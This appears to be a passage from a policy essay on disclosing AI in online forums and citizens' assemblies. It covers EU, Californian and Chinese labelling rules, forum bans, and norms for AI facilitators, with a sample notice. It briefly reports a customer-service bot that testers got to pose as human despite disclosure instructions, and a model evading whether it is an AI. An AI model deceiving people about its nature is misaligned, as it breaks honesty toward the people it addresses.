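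One objection to the bill concerned free speech. *AB 410* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, describes a letter from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The group argued that requiring all bots to disclose that they are bots, instead of only malicious or deceptive ones, would violate the First Amendment. A chatbot that gives answers its programmer wrote in advance, for instance, is a way for the programmer to speak.

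The committee replied that an AI which learns from data and writes its own answers has a weaker connection to anyone's speech. It also noted that courts review disclosure requirements less strictly than bans and routinely uphold them. The reply is fairly strong for a chatbot that runs by itself, but weaker for a political bot whose operators have carefully shaped its output to express their views, as the committee partly concedes. Even those operators could say everything they wanted if they labelled the bot.

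California has since passed another disclosure law, this one for customer service. It bans businesses with over $500 million in annual revenue from presenting a customer service chatbot as human, according to CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026). The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. Because the law covers only customer service, such a business could still run an undisclosed bot in a local planning forum without breaking it.

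### China's duties on users and platforms

Chinese law applies to people who post AI text as well as to companies that generate it. *China released new measures for labelling AI-generated and synthetic content* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes rules from four government agencies, in force since 1 September 2025, that cover text, images, audio and video. Companies that generate content must add labels, some visible to readers and others hidden in the file. Users who publish AI-generated content online must also declare it and use the platform's labelling function, according to *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (Loeb & Loeb, 2025).

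Platforms have to check for AI-generated content that users fail to declare. According to a translation of the rules, *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a platform that detects traces of AI generation must warn readers that the content is suspected of being AI-generated. The warning could help readers when an operator conceals a bot, but a human's comment could also get an official-looking warning. Detectors differ widely in how often they wrongly flag human writing, so the harm would depend heavily on which detector a platform chose.

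### Forum rules

Forums can set stricter rules than the law. Ho reports that r/ChangeMyView bans undisclosed bots and undisclosed AI-generated content, so the rule also covers a human member who pastes in an AI's reply. Hacker News bans AI-written comments even if they are labeled. In 2025, Wikipedia's editors agreed that they could strike out or collapse discussion comments that an AI had obviously written. This protects editors from answering long generated arguments, but it doesn't address AI text that is not obvious.

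A person joining a forum cannot assume that it requires disclosure of AI. *AI Rules?* (2024) found that among the largest 1 per cent of Reddit communities with rules, almost 19 per cent had one about AI. Larger communities were much more likely to have one, and such rules were most common in communities about art and celebrities. The share of communities with such rules has probably risen since then.

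Forum moderators can enforce rules much faster than regulators can, by deleting a comment or banning an account. But they usually don't know who is behind an account, and the operator can open another. The moderators of r/ChangeMyView learned of the covert experiment there only because the researchers told them.

### What developers ask of their models

Article 50 of the EU AI Act applies to finished AI systems, such as forum bots, not to the models inside them. The European Commission only encourages model developers to help with disclosure. But because developers train the models that write a bot's messages, they can influence the bot even when regulators haven't identified its operator.

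Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which it published in January 2026 and uses in training, prohibits Claude from denying that it is an AI to someone who asks directly and sincerely. A business may give Claude another name and personality but cannot override this rule. Claude can still play human characters in fiction. A user who asks Claude to play a human detective and then asks the detective whether he is human already knows the answer, so the question is not sincere.

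Such a rule helps only people who ask, and *RealityTest* found that people usually do not ask directly. A model can also avoid the question without denying that it is an AI, which may comply with the rule even though the person learns little.

Instructions to disclose can fail as well. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a 2024 test of a customer service bot from Bland AI. The bot had instructions to say that it was an AI, but testers easily got it to pose as a human in a mock call from a dermatology office. A developer's rule is useful as a backup, but a label that the forum's software displays beside every message is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

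### Four cases

The table applies the EU and Californian laws and forum rules to four situations. The EU fines are those described above.

| Case | EU AI Act | California's bot law | Rules of the forum or assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unlabelled bot in a forum | Provider must build in disclosure, or risk a fine | Applies only to deception over sales or elections; specifies no penalty | Moderators can ban the account if the forum requires disclosure |
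| An AI facilitator in an assembly | Provider must build in disclosure if the AI addresses members directly, or risk a fine | Unlikely to apply | Organisers can require more |
| An AI-drafted group statement | Deployer must label it when publishing it, unless a person reviews it and someone takes responsibility; otherwise risks a fine | Unlikely to apply | Organisers can require a label anyway |
| A member who pastes in AI text | No duty on a member acting privately | Unlikely to apply, because a person runs the account | Moderators can delete the text or ban the member if the forum has a rule |

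The forum bot is the clearest breach of Article 50, but it can be hard to tell who is responsible. An organisation that builds a bot for its own use counts as the provider. A hobbyist who builds one may also count as a provider, and the exclusion for private use covers only deployers. If the hobbyist uses a ready-made agent, the duty to build in disclosure falls on the company that supplied it. The forum is not liable under the Act merely for hosting the bot's posts.

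The European Commission accepts human approval of each message as a way to avoid the duty only if people properly review and send the messages and are the main participants in the conversation. The possibility of human review is not enough. On this reading, the duty would still apply if people reviewed comments shortly after a bot posted them, as the Zurich team's plan allowed.

Whether Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires an AI facilitator to be disclosed depends on what the facilitator does. Transcription and translation tools are not covered because they do not interact directly with people. The Stanford platform's private prompts to quiet members probably do count as interaction, so those members should be told that software is prompting them. But if one of them repeats an argument the software suggested, Article 50 does not entitle the other members to know where it came from.

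An AI-drafted statement can fall under both parts of Article 50. Members who send opinions to a mediator such as the Habermas Machine and receive drafts from it are interacting with an AI and should know this. A draft that only the group can see is not published, so the rule on public-interest text applies only when the organisers publish the final version.

Whether the statements then need a label depends on how they were reviewed. Members who rank and criticise drafts have engaged with the substance, but the Commission expects reviewers to have relevant knowledge and professional judgement and to check facts. An assembly's votes alone may not meet this standard. If a qualified official checks the statement and the city takes responsibility for it, the city may publish it without mentioning AI. Readers would then know who is responsible for the text, but not that much of its wording came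 from an AI.

The member who pastes in AI text is usually outside the Act because private individuals have no duties as deployers. Conventus Law describes a version of the guidelines with a narrower exclusion, which would not have covered someone who shared a fake video of a local mayor to criticise the mayor's policies. The final guidelines omit this limit and list fake videos that individuals share on social media as an excluded use. But a lobbyist who pastes in AI text at work is not acting privately, and may have to label it if it informs the public on a political question and nobody has properly reviewed it. China's rules would require even the private member to declare AI-generated text.

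### Rules on identity and rules on purpose

These rules mostly require people to disclose that they are using AI, but not what they are using it for. In California, a campaign that labels its bot is not liable under the bot law, even if the bot then deceives voters about the content of its messages. Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, deployers must tell people that a system is reading their emotions, but the European Commission says they do not have to explain why.

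The Commission's guidance on agents goes somewhat further by calling for an agent to disclose whom it represents. If a council's agent argued for a bus lane, group members would learn that it is an AI acting for the council, but not whether it was instructed to explain the plan fairly or to win support. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, disclosing the chatbot's aim and instructions reduced persuasion, but disclosing its identity did not.

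The EU already requires disclosure of purpose in political advertising. As Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain, Regulation 2024/900 requires political advertisements to be labelled as such and to name their sponsors. If a sponsor uses personal data to choose who sees an advertisement, recipients must also be told the main criteria and logic behind the selection. The regulation does not cover AI chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose it as a model for regulating them.

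| Rule | What the notice on the bus-lane agent would disclose |
|---|---|
| Article 50, from its text alone | This is an AI |
| Article 50, as the Commission interprets it for agents | This is an AI acting for the city council |
| A rule modelled on Regulation 2024/900 | This is political persuasion by an AI, and the city council is its sponsor |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's intent disclosure | This is an AI with instructions to win support for the bus lane, followed by those instructions |

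Operators have little reason to volunteer the fullest notice, since it would reduce their influence, and they could write a misleading one. A council might describe its agent as "here to answer your questions" and leave out the instruction to steer every answer towards the bus lane. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that such disclosures should be legally binding and open to audit. An auditor could compare the notice with the agent's actual instructions and a sample of its messages.

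The advertising model suits an AI agent that a sponsor sends to argue for a policy, since members need to know who wants to persuade them and of what. It fits an AI facilitator less well. A facilitator may have no position to promote and still influence the result by choosing whom to prompt, and naming its sponsor would not reveal how it makes that choice.

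## What an AI facilitator should tell the group

An AI facilitator should disclose more than an AI participant does, because its influence is harder to challenge. Members can answer a participant's argument, but a facilitator affects who gets to answer. They may also assume the facilitator is impartial. The OECD's *Mapping the risks and challenges of using AI for citizen participation* warns that many people see AI output as neutral, so they may accept it without checking.

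### How supposedly neutral facilitators shifted donations

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of influence in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*. In the larger of their two experiments, 675 people in groups of three discussed how to divide a donation budget among charities. Each group had three five-minute discussions: one without a facilitator, one with an AI that summarised, and one with an AI that mostly asked questions, for example when members agreed without giving reasons. The groups' choices helped determine real donations.

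Neither AI significantly increased agreement, but both changed where the money went. Members gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the questioning AI than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summarising AI. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and with 18 comparisons (nine charities and two AIs), some differences could arise by chance. But these two had p-values below 0.001, which chance would rarely produce even across that many comparisons.

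One possible cause, based on the transcripts, is that the AIs often repeated a division that a single member had proposed. This could make an unusual proposal the starting point for everyone's bargaining. If one member proposes 70, 20 and 10 per cent and the AI restates those numbers, the others may bargain from them instead of from equal shares.

No group could have detected this from its own discussion, because its members did not know what they would have decided without the AI. The researchers found it by comparing hundreds of discussions. Disclosure can help members challenge a particular prompt or summary, but someone also has to compare results across groups.

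### What members need to know about each power

A facilitator that invites quiet members to speak can bring out facts the group would otherwise miss. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) tested an AI facilitator on tasks in which only one member might hold a fact the others needed. Groups with the AI shared more information, and a wider range of it, without taking longer. The AI also did better than a human facilitator at drawing out and summarising information.

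However, equal turns are not always fair. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the assembly-design institute DemocracyNext, criticises software that gives everyone the same speaking time. Some people need longer to explain themselves, and a member who bursts into tears needs time to recover. The facilitator should therefore tell members what triggers an invitation to speak, whether others can see the invitation, and how to decline it or ask for more time.

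Group members should also be able to see how much each person has spoken, because their impressions may be wrong. In Parisi and colleagues' experiment, many people said the AI facilitators made the discussion more inclusive, but members took part about as unequally with an AI facilitator as without one. The average variance in members' number of messages was 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with the summarising AI and 2.14 with the questioning AI.

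A summary can replace what people said with the software's interpretation of it. Facilitators told Chwalisz and colleagues that a group loses energy when an AI sorts its ideas and organisers present the result as "what you said". Members need to know that the summary is a draft, what it is based on, and how to correct it before anyone else uses it.

The OECD warns that unfair AI moderation could censor particular people or opinions. On some online platforms, AI softens harsh messages before the recipient reads them, so the recipient may never learn how angry the writer was. Members should know the moderation rules, see where the software has hidden or changed something, and be able to appeal to a person. The whole group should be told about a change, not only the writer, because the others would not otherwise know that a view was missing.

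When a facilitator raises arguments the group hasn't made, members need to know where those arguments come from and how the software chooses among them. A facilitator that chooses which arguments to raise may also no longer be neutral.

### Whether a facilitator that adds arguments is neutral

According to the OECD, a facilitator guides the process and does not provide content or direct outcomes. By this standard, the bot Alex was not acting as a facilitator when it posted arguments from a list of expert views. Chwalisz and colleagues are more permissive and favour AI that points out views the group has passed over, or a strong unanswered objection to an emerging consensus.

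A rule that treats both sides alike can still help one of them. Suppose a list contains ten arguments for a bus lane and ten against, and a group has raised eight of the arguments for it and two of those against. If the software picks at random from the remaining ten, it will choose an argument against the lane 80 per cent of the time. If the group had raised mostly arguments against the lane, the same rule would mostly help supporters.

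The result also depends on who wrote the list. With 15 arguments for the lane and five against, the same group would have seven arguments left in favour and three against. The software would then choose an argument for the already dominant side 70 per cent of the time.

Helping the neglected side may be a good policy, but calling it "neutral" is misleading. It would be more accurate for the facilitator to tell members that it adds arguments from a published list and usually adds more for the side they have discussed less. Members could then object to the list or ask the facilitator to stop. Members also tended to rate the discussions in which Alex intervened as less representative of different views.

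A stricter alternative is to let the AI ask questions without supplying arguments. The reflection chatbot that Li and colleagues tested had instructions not to argue for or against the policy, praise or criticise the user's position, try to make anyone less extreme, or invent counterarguments just to challenge the user. These rules are short enough for organisers to print for every member. But if nobody in the group knows about the loading bay outside the pharmacy, the AI's questions may not bring it up, however many it asks.

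### The facilitator's role and how it communicates

In *Designing AI-Supported Focus Groups*, Wang and Dow (2026) classify AI support by its authority in the session and how it reaches people, and they distinguish three roles.

| Role | What the AI does | A risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Gives a human facilitator private suggestions | Draws attention to some topics without members seeing it |
| Co-host | Posts prompts and summaries to everyone while a human runs the session | Members treat its summary as the official version |
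| Host | Controls the agenda, turns and timing | The whole group follows its mistakes |

The AI can use text, voice or an avatar in each role. Text is the easiest to ignore. A voice carries more authority and interrupts more, so members may defer to it or hold back disagreement. An avatar can make people more self-conscious, because someone seems to be watching them.

Suppose an AI generates a question about the loading bay. As a tool, it sends the question to the human facilitator, who may drop it. As a co-host, it puts the question on a screen, and as a host, it could ask aloud and wait for an answer. The group is more likely to act on the question with each step from tool to host. Members should know about the AI in all three cases, even if the law does not require disclosure of a tool that never addresses them.

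Wang and Dow built the framework from earlier research and did not test the combinations. They also wrote about focus groups, which collect views for researchers. The same risks probably matter more in an assembly, where an AI that shifts the discussion may also shift the recommendations.

### Nine norms for AI facilitators

Published guidance gives organisers principles but little suggested wording. The OECD's *What can governments do?* recommends that governments be open about using AI in participation and give people a way to complain. Chwalisz and colleagues report that practitioners often struggle to explain how and why an assembly uses AI, and they leave guidance for members to future work. The norms below combine such principles with the evidence on facilitators.

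1. Name the facilitator as AI wherever it appears. Members can't use anything else they learn about the AI unless they know which messages come from it. The experiments with Alex leave open whether the label makes a moderator slightly less effective.

2. State what it can and cannot do. "Assistant" could describe anything from a note-taker to a host that cuts people off. Earlier research that Wang and Dow cite found that people's comfort with prompts to participate depended on how the system introduced them.

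3. Name the body that commissioned the AI and the company that runs it. Parisi and colleagues warn that a facilitator could come to serve the organisers instead of the group. Members who know that the council commissioned both the bus-lane plan and the AI can look out for this.

4. Make the instructions available. The OECD's principles for deliberative processes call for publishing the process design and all materials, and an AI's instructions are part of the design. Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, developed a facilitator with 53 rules in plain language, which has to cite the relevant rules each time it speaks or stays silent. A member could ask which rule led it to interrupt. The citation would help to check the AI's behaviour, although a language model can cite a rule that did not really drive its choice.

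5. Do not give it a human persona. A face, a life story or a warm voice could increase members' deference without improving the facilitation. The Stanford platform manages without one.

6. Keep a record of what it does. Gelauff and colleagues describe how the Stanford platform can store each prompt to a quiet member and what happened next. Auditors need such records to find the kind of steering that no single group can see. Recording also affects privacy, so organisers should ask first, as DemocracyNext's *AI policy* requires for its own meetings.

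7. Let members check summaries before anyone uses them. The citizens' assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, did this in 2026 with a tool called Dembrane, which transcribed the discussion through a phone on each table. DemocracyNext's *Lessons from Esch-sur-Alzette's first tech-supported, multilingual citizens' assembly* (2026) describes how members and human facilitators reviewed the tool's analysis after each small-group discussion and edited anything it had misunderstood. DemocracyNext helped to design the assembly and does not report how many mistakes members found, so the case shows that checking is practical but not how well it works.

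8. Keep a human within reach. The Stanford platform has a helpdesk that members can contact while they continue to follow the discussion. A human may not be necessary at every table, since a Finnish trial that Gelauff and colleagues describe found similar changes of opinion with the platform and with human moderators. But average changes of opinion would not show how well software handled the one member who was crying.

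9. Offer a way to opt out. Members in Esch could pause the recording when they wanted to keep something out of the transcript. Opting out of a facilitator is harder, because it affects everyone at the table, so organisers need to provide some tables without AI.

The norms can conflict. The tool in Esch protected speakers' privacy by not identifying them, but without that information a tool cannot detect who has been quiet. Organisers who want a tool to invite quiet members to speak have to collect more information about members and tell them that they are doing so.

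Members should also evaluate the facilitator afterwards. The OECD recommends an anonymous evaluation in which participants assess, among other things, whether the facilitation was independent. Their answers would need to be read alongside the record, because people's sense of inclusion did not match the number of messages well in Parisi and colleagues' experiment.

### How often to repeat the notice

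Repeating the full disclosure with every message would disrupt the discussion. The questioning AI in Parisi and colleagues' experiment posted about four messages in five minutes. At that rate, members would see the disclosure more than 280 times in six hours, and they would probably stop reading it long before the end.

People already complain about AI facilitators that talk too much. In the same experiment, 71 participants said the summarising AI should interrupt less. It wrote an average of 186 words per discussion, while the three members together wrote 128.

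Liu and colleagues found some evidence that an AI facilitator can work better when it says less. Their facilitator took 25 per cent fewer turns and used 29 per cent fewer words than AIs following instructions that experts wrote for each task. Members of its groups felt more comfortable speaking and reported less friction. The groups were in separate studies, so differences between the participants may explain some of the improvement. Better timing could also matter more than the number of messages.

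People can miss or forget a single announcement. Organisers could combine a full notice at the start with a short permanent label, such as "AI facilitator", beside every message. A label takes up no speaking time. They should repeat the full notice only when someone new joins or the AI's job changes, for example when it stops inviting speakers and starts drafting recommendations. None of these experiments varied how often the AI identified itself, so this schedule is a reasonable guess.

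### How to keep sceptics in the room

An invitation that discloses an AI facilitator may discourage people who distrust AI. The assembly in Esch invited 10,000 residents, and 551 registered, according to its *Recommendations & Final Report* by Anton and Thielen (2026). If this disclosure reduced registrations by the 16 per cent that the German survey of the AI penalty suggests, about 465 people would still register, more than 11 for each of 40 seats. The organisers could easily fill the assembly, but it might include too few AI sceptics.

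Better software cannot correct for an unrepresentative group. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) points out that analysing the group's input more accurately does not make the group more representative.

Organisers should mention the AI in the invitation letter rather than wait until the first morning, when people are less likely to leave. Waiting would probably bring in more sceptics, but they would have good reason to feel tricked. The paragraph that mentions the AI should also promise that people can take part without it. The OECD already recommends in-person or low-tech alternatives, mainly for people who lack digital skills or access.

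If eight of an assembly's 40 members object to the AI and all sit at one AI-free table, members at the other four tables won't hear their views. Two AI-free tables could each seat four objectors and four other members. The other three tables would still have no objectors, so the whole assembly should discuss the results together.

Some distrust of AI comes from experience. The OECD describes how a skewed algorithm in the Netherlands led to 26,000 families being wrongly accused of childcare benefit fraud. Chwalisz and colleagues warn that introducing AI where distrust is high could undermine trust in the whole assembly. They want guidance that helps members judge the technology without pressing them to accept it. If many people object at registration, the organisers should be prepared to run the assembly without an AI facilitator.

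### A sample disclosure for a 40-person assembly

Esch's final report contains a useful example of disclosure after the event. It names Dembrane, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the translation tool DeepL, explains what each did, and states that the facilitation team reviewed all AI-assisted output. Members also need this kind of information before they start.

The notice below is for an imaginary assembly of 40 people at five tables of eight. The AI is a co-host that posts text on a screen at each table, and a human facilitator sits with each group. The left column contains the full notice, which takes about two minutes to read aloud.

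| What the organisers tell members | Why the sentence is there |
|---|---|
| "An AI will help to run the discussion at your table." | It comes first so that nobody meets the AI before knowing what it is. |
| "Its messages appear under the name 'AI facilitator', and it has no vote." | Members learn how to recognise its messages and that they do not need to win its support. |
| "The city council is paying for it, and Harbour Facilitation, the company running this assembly, wrote its instructions." | Members can consider both organisations' interests and know who is responsible. |
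| "It can invite people to speak, show arguments you have not discussed and draft a summary." | A list of powers helps members to notice if the AI does anything else. |
| "To do this, it transcribes your discussion and measures how long each person speaks." | Members might not expect the AI to measure individuals, so the notice has to mention it. |
| "You can pause the recording at any time." | People can share something private without leaving the table. |
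| "The arguments come from the list in your information pack, and most will support the side you have discussed less." | Members can check the list, and they will not mistake the AI's choice for a judgement about which side is right. |
| "We have not told it to favour any outcome, but its choices may still influence you." | The first half is a promise that an auditor can check. The second half discourages members from treating the AI as neutral. |
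| "Only your human facilitator can stop someone from speaking." | It rules out the most serious use of AI moderation and tells members whom to challenge. |
| "You will check and correct the summary before anyone else sees it." | Members keep control of what others will read as their view. |
| "You can read its instructions and a record of its messages at the help desk." | Those who want details can get them without everyone having to listen to them. |
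| "If you prefer a table without AI, tell any of us now or later, and you will keep your place and your payment." | People may change their minds after seeing the AI, and they should not lose anything by objecting. |
| "For complaints about the AI, speak to Ms Okafor, who works for neither the council nor the company." | A named, independent person makes it easier to complain about the organisers themselves. |

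The organisers would have to change the notice if the facts were different. For example, if the AI could mute people, the notice would need to say when it does so and how to appeal. The organisers could also test the notice before the first discussion by checking whether members can say who wrote the AI's instructions, what it can do and how to avoid it. If many members could not, the organisers should explain the notice again before switching the AI on.
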